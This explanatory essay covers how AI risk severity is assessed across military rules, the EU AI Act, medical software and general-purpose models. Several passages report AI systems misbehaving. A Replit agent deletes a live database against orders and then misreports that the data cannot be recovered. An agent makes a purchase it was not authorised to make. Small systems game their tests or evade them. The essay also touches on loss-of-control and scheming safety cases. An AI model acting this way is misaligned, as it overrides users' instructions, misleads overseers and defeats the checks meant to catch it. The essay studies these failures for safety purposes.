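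The EU's AI Act excludes systems used only for military purposes, and no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Governments have discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The group of experts there works by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. Its members have considered banning weapons that cannot comply with the law of armed conflict and regulating the rest. The group's mandate was to report to the convention's review conference in November 2026. In December 2024, the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, to hold additional talks in New York. Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against.

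None of these rules has an agreed standard for what counts as enough human control. One expert interviewed by Small Wars Journal (2026) thinks this ambiguity serves the people who deploy the weapons. The ambiguity also makes the rules hard to test. An engineer can check whether an operator can stop a weapon within ten seconds, but can't check whether the operator's judgement is "appropriate" until someone defines the word.

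### Nuclear command

An error in nuclear command could kill hundreds of millions of people. Multiplying that toll by a tiny probability could make the risk look ordinary, but nobody could confirm the probability by testing, because no test can reproduce a real nuclear crisis.

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched first one missile and then four more. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real attack would involve far more missiles, and ground radars had not confirmed the launches. He reported a false alarm. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as missile launches. Unlike the Patriot crews, Petrov could draw on a second source of information, and on a general understanding of war that was not part of the warning system.

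Several governments have promised to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. In 2022, the United States, Britain and France committed to keeping humans in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use them. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The following month, the US Congress made it national policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's decision to use them.

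The 2022 commitment is much stronger because it covers "informing" the decision as well as the decision itself. A missile can travel between continents in about 30 minutes, which leaves a president only a few minutes to decide how to respond. If an AI wrongly reports an attack and recommends a response, a human still makes the decision, but on false information and with almost no time to check it. Such commitments are political statements that other countries can't easily verify.

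However, banning all uses of AI connected to nuclear forces would go too far. For example, software that predicts when a radar needs repair could prevent false alarms. AI is safest where an independent source would reveal its errors before anyone acted on them.

### Are safety thresholds getting weaker?

Heidy Khlaaf, who also proposed the hazard table for AI, and Sarah Myers West argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (April 2025) that the AI industry is weakening military safety standards. They start from the work of Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the first atomic bombs and later developed methods of risk analysis for nuclear power. Starr thought that in a democracy technologists should estimate risks and society should decide how much risk to accept. For nuclear power, he recommended an upper limit of one death a year per 10,000 people, which is also the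 limit that Britain's safety regulator now uses for members of the public.

Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies have taken over that decision, using a supposed arms race with China to justify greater risks. They also accuse the companies of "safety revisionism", which means giving established terms weaker definitions. A traditional safety case shows that a system meets a safety target for a stated use, but in Google DeepMind's safety framework, developers derive a target from the safety case. A military buyer who hears that a model has a safety case may therefore assume that the model passed a much stricter examination than it did.

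They make a similar objection to general benchmarks. Aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design against requirements for that type, and no test can certify "vehicles" in general. Likewise, a high score on a set of puzzles is weak evidence that a model can identify a target.

These criticisms of the terminology are persuasive, but it is harder to show that armed forces have approved weapons they would previously have rejected. Khlaaf and Myers West mainly document changes in language and evaluation methods, and military secrecy makes stronger evidence hard to obtain. They give one relevant example, a Pentagon task force on language models that ended with the creation of a unit for rapid experimentation. The unit has published few details of its testing methods.

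They also reject human performance as a standard for AI, because AI fails in different and unpredictable ways. This goes too far for weapons. If a human gunner would kill more civilians than an automated one, that is a strong reason to consider the automated gun. The comparison has to include rare failures that affect every copy at once, and the automated gun should still have to meet an absolute limit.

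NSPM-11, which came out 14 months after their paper, addresses part of the criticism. It requires AI for national security to be reliable, robust and controllable, and orders standard testing methods and plans for a test range. But it doesn't set an acceptable rate of unintended engagements, and it leaves the decisions to the executive branch, so the public would still have little say in how much risk to accept.

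### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026, a dispute over who may limit the military use of an AI model went to court. According to Vinh Nguyen in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, refused to drop two contract limits that barred the use of its model in lethal autonomous weapons and in mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for "all lawful purposes".

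Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February that autonomous weapons might prove critical for national defence, but he objected that current models were too unreliable and would endanger both soldiers and civilians. The government's case was about authority. Heise online's *Anthropic vs. Pentagon* quotes the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, as saying that command of the military lay with the president and the department, "not with a technology company". Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that, at a hearing in May, the government's lawyer also argued that the government could not trust Anthropic because the company might introduce new limits later.

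The Pentagon responded by declaring Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that the government also ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. Anthropic's lawyer argued that the government could simply have stopped buying the model. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) notes the argument that such designations typically apply to companies from countries the US regards as adversaries.

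The Pentagon had used two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. On 26 March, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked one designation, but on 8 April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other. MeriTalk reports that the appeals judges weighed one company's limited financial loss against judicial interference in military supplies during an active conflict, and favoured the government.

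In the later California ruling, the court also found against the government and called the official record behind the measures "slim". A senior Pentagon official replied that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*.

NSPM-11 has since made the government's position general policy. Agencies must ensure that no company can, without the government's knowledge and approval, disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system that troops depend on. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, although they can grant temporary exceptions. Part of this has a sound safety reason, since a supplier that switched off a missile-defence system during an attack could cause many deaths. But a supplier may be the first to discover a dangerous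 fault, so the approval process needs to be fast enough for urgent repairs.

The two sides were partly answering different questions, because a government can have the right to decide how its weapons work even when a model is unfit for a particular weapon. Suppliers of ordinary components routinely state the conditions in which their products work, and a customer who uses a product outside those conditions needs new evidence that it is safe. "All lawful purposes" is too broad to serve as an intended purpose in a risk assessment, because it covers both a supply plan and an autonomous attack. Even if the Pentagon is entitled to every lawful use, its engineers still have to assess each one separately.

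## How laws sort AI systems by use

Lawmakers, like engineers, mostly assess an AI system by its use. The EU's AI Act bases most of its strictest duties on a system's intended purpose, so the same language model can be almost unregulated in an advertising agency and heavily regulated in a hospital. Because regulators can't calculate the risk of every product on the market, the Act relies on lists of uses that legislators judged in advance to be dangerous.

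The Act defines risk in Article 3(2) much as Guide 51 does, but the definition has little effect on how systems are classified, because a provider can determine its system's class without estimating any probability. The provider of a high-risk system makes that estimate later, when it has to assess the system's risks and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. "High-risk" is therefore a legal category, and a system can belong to it even if a careful assessment would find the risk small.

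### Placing a system in the AI Act

The provider, usually the company that develops the system, does the sorting, and national authorities can check the result. It can work through six questions:

1. Does the Act apply? It excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a police force starts using a military system for ordinary policing, the exclusion no longer covers that use.
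2. Is the practice banned?
3. Is the system a regulated product such as a lift or a medical device, or a safety component of one, and does product law require an outside body to assess that product? If so, the system is high-risk.
4. Is the use listed in Annex III? If so, the system is high-risk unless it qualifies for an exemption. The annex covers eight areas, including employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement.
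5. For a listed use, does an exemption in Article 6(3) apply?
6. Does the system talk to people or generate content? If so, Article 50 may require disclosure, whatever the other answers are.

The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, lists nine banned practices, including social scoring, indiscriminately collecting facial images from the internet to build recognition databases, and inferring people's emotions at work or school. The ninth ban, which took effect on 2 December 2026, covers systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. It also covers systems built for other purposes if they foreseeably and repeatably produce such images and lack adequate safeguards. This part of the ban depends on what a system can do and how well its safeguards work, not only on its purpose.

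Article 6(3) exempts a listed use if the AI only performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already finished, looks for patterns in past decisions, or prepares material for a later assessment. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a program that handles visa applications can qualify if it turns scanned documents into text and files them in fixed folders. If it also labels documents "useful" or "less useful", it is unlikely to count as narrowly procedural, because labelling them involves a judgement that could influence the decision.

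An AI system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work.

A provider can't avoid the high-risk class just by requiring a person to approve each output. The European Commission treats human oversight as a duty that comes with the class. This is sensible because the provider can't observe how carefully each customer's staff will check the outputs. Splitting a system into harmless-looking modules doesn't avoid the class either, since linked AI agents that together influence a decision about someone count as one system.

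### One language model in four jobs

Suppose that four companies build products on the same language model. Nothing in the model differs, but the Act sorts the products like this:

| Use | Is it listed in Annex III? | Can Article 6(3) exempt it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting adverts for shoes | No | Not needed | At most, transparency duties |
| Screening job applicants | Yes, under employment | No, because ranking applicants involves profiling | High-risk |
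| Triaging emergency patients | Yes, under essential services | No, because it evaluates each patient's health | High-risk |
| Running part of a power grid | Only if it is a safety component and the operator is a designated critical entity | Unlikely if it directly protects the grid | Depends on its function and the operator |

The advertising tool passes the first two questions and is not a safety component. Its provider may have to mark generated content so that software can detect it, and an advertiser who publishes a deepfake has to disclose it. A small change in purpose can move the tool into a different class, because Annex III also lists systems meant to influence elections and systems that target job adverts at particular people.

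The recruitment tool is high-risk even if a manager reads every application. A tool that only converted CVs to a common format, without scoring, ranking or filtering the applicants, might qualify for an exemption.

The triage tool may qualify as high-risk by both routes, since software that helps diagnose or treat patients can also be a medical device. Under the EU's medical-device regulation, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally needs an outside assessment, and it moves into a higher risk class if a wrong decision could cause death or serious deterioration. Severity therefore affects the tool's status under the AI Act indirectly, through the product law that determines whether it needs an outside assessment.

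The power-grid tool is the hardest to classify. If it forecasts demand so that the operator can buy electricity more cheaply, the European Commission would normally regard it as optimisation and leave it outside the high-risk class. If it disconnects a line to prevent a fire, it performs a safety function, but it is high-risk under this entry only if a government has designated the operator as critical. Governments may keep those designations confidential, so a provider may not know whether its customer has been designated. The draft guidelines suggest that providers can meet the high-risk requirements anyway, or that buyers can demand this in contracts without revealing their status.

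Under the general part of the draft guidelines, the European Commission would treat a general-purpose assistant as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising shows the assistant sorting CVs. Separate duties apply to the general-purpose model itself.

If the provider excludes high-risk uses, responsibility can pass to the customer. A company that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. A small employer who adapts an ordinary chatbot to rank job applicants could therefore take on obligations written for software developers, probably without realising it.

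### What changed in 2026

The European Union's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the standards and national authorities they depend on weren't ready. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the start date and changed some of the classification rules.

Sources give different dates for the EU's adoption of the regulation. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline updated in October 2026, gives 29 May 2026. The Official Journal dates the regulation 8 July, which is consistent with the other recorded dates. According to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026), Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's approval on 29 June.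 The regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on AI for non-consensual sexual images and child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses listed in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities that were already in use or on sale |

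Other systems already on the market when the high-risk duties start are exempt until their design changes significantly. If a provider sells one copy of a recruitment tool in November 2027, it can keep selling identical copies without meeting the new requirements. This means companies don't have to withdraw existing products, but it also gives them a reason to avoid major redesigns, including ones that would make a product safer.

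The amendments also clarify what a safety component is. An AI that only provides convenience or improves performance does not count unless its failure would endanger health and safety. That exception matters because many dangerous functions have another stated purpose. For example, a company might market a feature that speeds up a driverless warehouse truck as a way to deliver more pallets. If a malfunction could make the truck hit a worker, the feature is still a safety component.

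The European Union moved most of the rules for machinery such as this truck out of the AI Act. The Commission now has to add equivalent requirements to the machinery regulation, and they should apply by 2 August 2028. The truck's maker will therefore find its main duties in machinery law. The photo album is neither a regulated product nor a listed use.

Providers still lack most of the technical standards they need. A system that follows the EU's harmonised standards is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. According to the European Parliament, by October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management for AI providers, and were still developing the rest. In November, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reported a request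 for more openness about how these standards are written.

The guidance on classification isn't settled either. The Commission published draft guidelines on 19 May 2026 and extended the consultation to 23 July. It planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy, a compliance company. The guidelines won't be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but national authorities will probably follow them. The draft predates the amended definition of a safety component, so its examples need updating.

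### Federal agencies in the United States

The White House's budget office issued memorandum M-25-21 to federal agencies in April 2025. Under the memorandum, an AI use is "high-impact" if the output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The memorandum also lists uses that agencies should presume to be high-impact, such as controlling safety-critical parts of infrastructure or helping to diagnose patients.

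For a high-impact use, an agency has to test the system before deployment, assess its likely impact, monitor it, train its operators and arrange suitable human oversight. Where appropriate, the agency must also give people affected by the system's decisions a way to appeal. An agency that can't meet these requirements must stop using the system, unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver.

The general definition can cover a dangerous use that nobody thought to list, which Annex III can't do until the Commission amends it. But an agency has to decide whether an output is a "principal basis" for its decision, and it has an interest in answering no. Officials who always follow an AI's recommendation may sincerely describe it as one input among several.

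The memorandum's scope is also much narrower. A triage tool in a federal veterans' hospital could be high-impact, while the same tool in a private hospital would fall outside the memorandum, even though the same mistake could kill patients in either hospital. The private hospital would have to look to other rules, including those for medical devices.

### Medical software: the patient's condition and the software's role

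Medical-device regulators have a scheme that comes closer to rating severity. In 2014 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, proposed sorting medical software by how serious the patient's condition is and how much the software's output contributes to the decision. Category IV has the highest impact:

| Patient's condition | Treats or diagnoses | Drives clinical management | Informs clinical management |
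|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

Software that decides which emergency patients a doctor should see first drives the management of critical conditions, so it belongs in category III. If the same model only summarised the patients' medical histories, it would inform their care and be in category II. It would be in category I if it were used to suggest a cream for mild acne.

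This matrix, like the US military's index for software, leaves out how often the software errs. This is reasonable at an early stage, when nobody has measured the error rate. But the category then determines how much evidence is needed and can't replace that evidence.

The lower rating for software that just informs a doctor is justified only if the doctor has other information and time to use it. If a doctor relies on a summary that omits a drug allergy, the error may be as deadly as a wrong prescription. An assessor should therefore choose the column based on what doctors do with the output, even if it is described in the manual as background information.

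The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts devices into three legal classes according to the controls needed to make them reasonably safe and effective, rather than by the IMDRF categories. US law doesn't regulate some decision-support software as a device if, among other conditions, a health professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations. In 2022 guidance, the FDA reasoned that software for time-critical decisions fails this condition because the professional has no time for that review. A triage tool for stroke patients would therefore still be regulated as a device even if it displayed its full reasoning.

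### Where a list misses the severity

A major advantage of a list over a risk estimate is that a provider can't lower its system's class by being optimistic about probabilities. Boeing rated MCAS on the assumption that pilots would respond well, but the provider of a recruitment tool can't keep it out of Annex III by assuming that managers will be alert. The provider can also find out the system's class before training a model.

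When laws sort AI systems by use, a system's class can be a poor guide to the harm it could cause. Under the draft guidelines, a smart watch that tells its owner they seem sad is high-risk because it recognises emotions. A system that detects a driver falling asleep is not high-risk under the same entry, because fatigue is a physical state. Yet a missed warning on a motorway can kill several people, while a wrong mood reading will usually do little harm. Vehicle safety law may still regulate the driver monitor.

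Other examples in the draft guidelines depend on fine distinctions. The European Commission counts software that detects worn parts of critical infrastructure as a safety component if skipping the maintenance could lead directly to injury. But it excludes a predictive-maintenance tool for roads that is one precaution among several. The distinction is defensible because assessors following the draft also consider whether a backup would prevent the harm. But applying it requires the kind of analysis the list was supposed to make unnecessary, and engineers could easily disagree about whether the other precautions are good enough.

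There is little evidence on how well companies can apply the categories. In 2023 appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes AI in business, tried to classify a collection of AI systems under the draft Act and could not classify a large share of them with certainty. The study predates the final exemptions and the Commission's examples, so it doesn't measure how much uncertainty remains. It suggests, though, that a list is less predictable than it looks when it contains terms such as "safety component". A more useful test now would be to give several companies and authorities the same system descriptions and compare their classifications.

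The European Commission must review the list every year and can add uses that pose comparable risks. This should correct some omissions, but probably only after people have noticed the harm or a new kind of product has become common.

### Should rights depend on risk?

Some critics reject regulating AI by risk at all. In 2021 the digital-rights group Access Now argued that the EU should regulate AI on the basis of rights instead, because companies have to respect people's rights however low the risk of a violation. On this view, if a city scans every face in a station, faster arrests don't make up for an innocent person's loss of privacy. Letting a company decide how much risk to a right is acceptable would treat the right as something to be traded for other benefits.

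The Act only partly answers this objection. It bans some practices without weighing their benefits case by case, and the European Commission stresses that listing a system as high-risk does not make its use lawful. Data-protection and anti-discrimination law still apply, and some deployers must assess the effects on fundamental rights before using a high-risk system. Ordinary law also limits most rights, and courts ask whether an interference is necessary and proportionate. But courts do this in public and hear from the person affected, while a provider records its first judgement of acceptable risk in its own files, which rejected job applicants may never see. Rating the risk to each right separately would make that judgement easier to challenge.

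Companies and some lawyers make the opposite complaint. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the 2026 amendments were mostly cosmetic and bought time. The European Union concedes part of this in the amending regulation, which says that delays in issuing standards and establishing authorities made compliance more burdensome than expected.

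Defenders can point out that the list covers a limited set of uses and that the exemptions remove some of those. The amendments also simplify paperwork for smaller companies and let the Commission limit requirements that duplicate product law. These changes reduce the work of showing that a system is safe, which is easier to justify than reducing protection. Delay is a worse remedy. It helps companies that are waiting for standards, but job applicants rejected by a faulty recruitment tool in the meantime get none of the new safeguards.

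The complaint is strongest for systems near the bottom of the high-risk class. Industrial safety standards have four integrity levels, but the AI Act puts a tool that ranks applicants for a summer job and one that ranks patients in an emergency department in a single high-risk class. Providers may consider a system's intended purpose when deciding how accurate it must be and how to manage its risks, so the two tools don't need identical evidence. But until the missing standards define what is enough, the maker of the recruitment tool may do far more work than the tool's risk warrants, and the maker of the triage tool may do far less.

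## Judging models that have no single use

Methods for rating severity start from a stated use, as do most of the AI Act's strictest duties. A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, has no single stated use because its developer finishes it before most customers have decided what to do with it.

Suppose a model gives a million answers a day and gets one in 1,000 wrong. If one answer in 10,000 sets a drug dose or controls a machine, the model makes a dangerous error about once every ten days. The developer can measure the error rate before release, but customers determine the share of dangerous uses and may change it without telling anyone. Rating the model by its worst use would put every capable model in the top category, but a rating based on typical use would ignore the rare errors that kill people.

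### Is safety a property of the model?

Khlaaf concludes that evaluating the risk of general models has become "intractable", because nobody has defined the conditions in which they should work and they have too many possible applications. The remedy is to assess each use separately. This suits a hospital that buys a model and can describe the wards where it will be used, but it doesn't cover deliberate misuse such as fraud, because fraudsters won't assess the harm they might cause.

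In *AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 essay in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor focus on such deliberate misuse. They argue that a model usually lacks the information it would need to refuse the right requests. A phishing email may just tell its reader that a deadline is near and ask them to click on a link. The malicious content is on the linked web page, which the model never receives, so the model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails.

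They make the same argument about disinformation. Even a model that never produced a false sentence could summarise news stories for someone who then adds misleading context. They cite research in which true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones.

Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences outside the model, where attackers use its output. Email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses stop phishing messages whether a person or a model wrote them. A company that hosts a model can also review an account's past requests. This is easier than judging each request as it arrives, because hundreds of requests reveal more about a user's intentions than one does.

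Narayanan and Kapoor allow some exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful however they are used, so a model should refuse to make them. The essay first listed non-consensual intimate images of adults as another exception, until a reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether the person pictured has consented. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted the correction, but added that refusing all nudes is a worthwhile tradeoff for many developers, unlike refusing all emails. This suggests that blocking something in the model makes sense when the harm is serious and few legitimate users would miss what is blocked.

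Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies to Narayanan and Kapoor that developers should sometimes act on the model and sometimes on the system or its setting, and that ruling out either one across the board is unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that testing and aligning models has some use, so the two sides mainly disagree about how many exceptions there are to the claim that safety is not a model property.

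Biological weapons are the hardest case. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that most of an attacker's questions would concern ordinary biology, so a developer could be sure a model wouldn't help only if it refused to assist with any bioengineering. But a developer can reduce the help without eliminating it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites early evidence that filtering the training data can robustly prevent a model from learning complex scientific subjects, though filtering works less well against simple tendencies such as rudeness. Removing knowledge after training is less reliable than filtering it out beforehand, because determined users can often recover it with clever prompts or further training.

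A model that lacks a piece of dangerous knowledge lacks it in every application, so this is a property of the model. How much this improves safety still depends on what attackers could find elsewhere. The following table separates the dangers that people in this dispute often conflate.

| Danger | Example | What an assessor must know besides the model |
|---|---|---|
| Accident in a chosen use | A wrong dose in a hospital | What the output triggers and who checks it |
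| Misuse that looks like ordinary use | A phishing email | Where the link leads, and what else the user has asked for |
| Output that is harmful in itself | Sexual images of children | Almost nothing |
| Rare knowledge that helps to kill many people | Help with producing a pathogen | Who can use the model, and what they could do without it |
| Harm before release | An agent damages its developer's own systems | What the developer lets it reach |

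### Harm before release

Korzekwa (2023), in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, objects to the separate assumption that a developer can build an AI, test it, and then either release it or send it back for more work. Tests can mislead, and an advanced AI could do harm during training and testing.

One of Korzekwa's examples is a program that learned to classify images with suspicious speed. The images came from two databases, one slower than the other, and the program had learned to measure how long each image took to load. In another, a simulated robot hand learned to hover between the camera and an object, so that human judges thought it was grasping the object. In a third, a researcher simulating the evolution of self-copying programs tested each mutant separately and deleted any that copied itself faster than its parent. The programs evolved to recognise the test and stop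 copying themselves during it.

These examples show how a system can pass a test for the wrong reason. They come from small experiments, so they can't show how often this happens in large models or how much harm would follow. Korzekwa's second argument depends on AI being able to break out of its test environment and gain influence elsewhere. The possible harm would then be greater than for ordinary products, and most of it would fall on people outside the company.

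However, in industries that do product safety well, a final test is only part of the process. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, point out that aircraft engines are safe because of engineering decisions throughout their development, not because test planes don't crash. They criticise AI developers for basing their safety arguments mainly on tests of the finished model. Korzekwa, who disclaims expertise in product regulation, also accepts that such rules may be part of a good approach. The objection is therefore strongest against a single test before release.

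A developer's own use of a model also counts as a use, and the developer is well placed to describe it. Its staff know, or can find out, which teams run the model, on which computers and with what access. Khlaaf wants this kind of description, and it requires no guesses about future customers. Ziosi and colleagues note that companies often use their most advanced systems internally first and reveal little about how they decide to do so. They point to proposals to borrow from the rules for reactor research and dangerous pathogens, where an accident can happen long before there is a product.

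### Thresholds based on capability

Since developers cannot list every use, they mostly assess what a model can do. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a company promises to add safeguards or to stop. In 2025 one of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. A company can test for that ability in advance, but Google DeepMind had a threshold that a model would cross only after it had been used to speed up AI development substantially beyond its historical rate.

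Stix and colleagues describe how little researchers agree on the basis for such levels. Researchers disagree about which abilities are necessary for loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct or stop an AI. They also disagree about what each ability consists of, for example whether an AI that survives on its own must be able to copy itself. Nobody has established the level at which an ability becomes dangerous, and an AI that stays below every separate threshold may still be dangerous because it combines two moderate abilities.

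A capability is also only one part of a risk. For a crime such as ransomware, in which attackers lock a firm's files and demand payment, the expected harm in a year is roughly

Harm = number of attempts × P(success) × harm from each success

In an invented example, criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, succeed in 2% of them and do $1 million of damage each time, for a total of $20 million. A new model then makes attacks easier, so attempts rise to 1,500 and the success rate to 3%. The annual harm is now $45 million, and the model is responsible for the extra $25 million. A test of the model's hacking skill mainly helps estimate the success rate. If the developer closes criminals' accounts quickly, or firms keep better backups, the risk falls but the test score stays the same.

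Severity here means the damage in a particular scenario, and likelihood depends on human choices as well as errors. Ziosi and colleagues object that capability thresholds use a model's ability as a stand-in for risk and often neglect outside factors such as those choices, which makes it hard to say how strong safeguards should be. They describe newer work that breaks attacks into steps and estimates each one, including nine such risk models for cyberattacks. For loss of control, there are no past cases from which to estimate the steps.

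The $25 million figure is a marginal risk, the increase over what would have happened anyway. Companies choose different baselines, such as the world before AI, their own previous model or a competitor's current one. A baseline that is updated with each release can hide a steady rise in risk. If each release adds 10% to the risk from the one before, each increase looks small, but after ten releases the risk is 2.6 times its original level.

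Feakins and colleagues compare the companies' levels with the safety integrity levels used in industry. Unlike those, the companies' levels rest on voluntary commitments, with no required reduction in risk and no common standard. Still, capability thresholds have an advantage over a risk estimate, because a developer can check a model against the thresholds before anyone has misused it and can't pass by assuming that users will be careful.

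### The EU's duties for the largest models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, and the strictest apply to those that pose a "systemic risk". A model legally falls in this group if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. As adopted in 2024, the Act presumes this if training the model took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A developer can calculate the number of operations before training starts, but it does not measure how severe or likely harm is. Narayanan and Kapoor think policymakers have no meaningful basis for choosing any such threshold.

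The developer of a model in this class must evaluate it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in 2025, sets out one way to comply. It names four risks that every such developer has to consider: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to Stix and colleagues, a systemic risk under the code must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale through the businesses that use the model. A fatal error in one hospital would therefore normally fall under the rules on high-risk systems.

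The code lets developers express a risk as a word such as "moderate", as a cell in a matrix or as a range of probabilities with a range of damage in euros. It also requires a safety margin between the measured level of risk and the acceptable one. The margin has to allow for tests that miss some of what a model can do, for later improvements and for safeguards that users bypass. In February 2026, Ziosi and colleagues found that companies' own frameworks often lacked such margins. Some companies treated a crossed threshold as a reason to stop, while others treated it as a reason to strengthen security.

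Someone also has to be responsible for the decision. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) explains that each developer must assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. Ownership and assurance should be separate so that a manager who wants to release a model is not the only person judging whether it is ready.

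### What an agent can reach

An AI agent carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running code or sending emails. The harm from an agent's mistake depends heavily on its access, which an assessor can inspect without knowing everything the model might be able to do. Suppose that an agent wrongly issues a command to delete every record it can find:

| What the agent can change | Worst credible result |
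|---|---|
| A practice copy of a database | Someone makes a new copy |
| The live database, but not the backups | The business stops for some hours |
| The live database and the backups | The records are gone for good |
| The software on every customer's computer | Hospitals, airlines and banks stop working at once |

In *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), Stix and colleagues turn this into a procedure with three parts:

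- **Deployment context** is the use together with the place. An AI that transcribes archive documents for an army is a different risk from one that helps the same army choose targets. The assessor asks whether a malfunction could be severe, and whether it could spread to connected systems before anyone can respond.
- **Affordances** are the means of acting that the surroundings provide, such as an internet connection, an email account or the ability to create accounts with a cloud provider. The assessor asks whether the task needs each one, and lists everything it would make possible.
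- **Permissions** are what the agent may do with those means. An agent may have access to a social media site and be allowed to read posts but not to publish any. It should get the minimum that its task requires.

A coding agent made by Replit shows why the difference between an instruction and a permission matters. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was using it to build an application and had told it to make no more changes. The agent still deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It then wrongly reported that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin recovered them. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate practice databases from live ones.

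Lemkin's instruction was the weakest kind of safeguard because nothing outside the model enforced it. Replit's separation would have prevented the deletion even if the agent had issued the same command. Stix and colleagues class the incident as a "deviation", a failure that does limited harm and is easy to contain. They give the same label to a purchase that OpenAI's agent Operator made without asking, when the user had only wanted it to find the cheapest option. A similar deletion at a hospital without backups might have delayed operations and caused deaths.

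An accident can become severe even if whoever causes it has no unusual ability. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples that did not involve AI agents. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide. By one estimate, this may have cost the British economy alone £2.3 billion. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million.

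In both cases, a routine change had privileged access to a system that acted faster than people could intervene, and the ordinary checks failed. An agent with permission to install such changes could do similar damage by mistake. A team that tests only for dangerous abilities might still clear the agent to install them, because making a bad change takes no special skill. The usual remedies are to try each change on a few machines first and to give the agent no way to skip that step.

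Restricting access has drawbacks, as Stix and colleagues acknowledge. An agent that can't send email can't answer customers, and businesses will be under pressure to grant more access as agents improve. Future systems might also persuade people to grant it or find ways around the limits. The approach suits present systems well, but it protects against harm only as long as someone keeps the list of permissions short.

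### A safety case without a definition of severe harm

Barrett and colleagues cited these accidents in their review of a safety case that Google DeepMind published in 2025. In it, Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The reviewers wanted to know how critical the system was, since that determines how strong the evidence should be, but the document left out much of the information they needed.

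It did not define severe harm. In a separate paper, DeepMind researchers had described it as harm that significantly affects humanity, and left the exact threshold to society, as Chauncey Starr would have. But an assessor needs a provisional figure in the meantime, and stating one lets readers challenge it. Barrett and colleagues set their own threshold, drawing on a New York law and a British government scale. They counted a single incident as severe if it caused losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.

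By that threshold, the CrowdStrike outage was severe but Knight Capital's loss was not, even though the reviewers give both as examples of severe harm. On the US military's scale, Knight's loss would be catastrophic, because it was 46 times the $10 million minimum for that category. The word "severe" therefore conveys little without a number.

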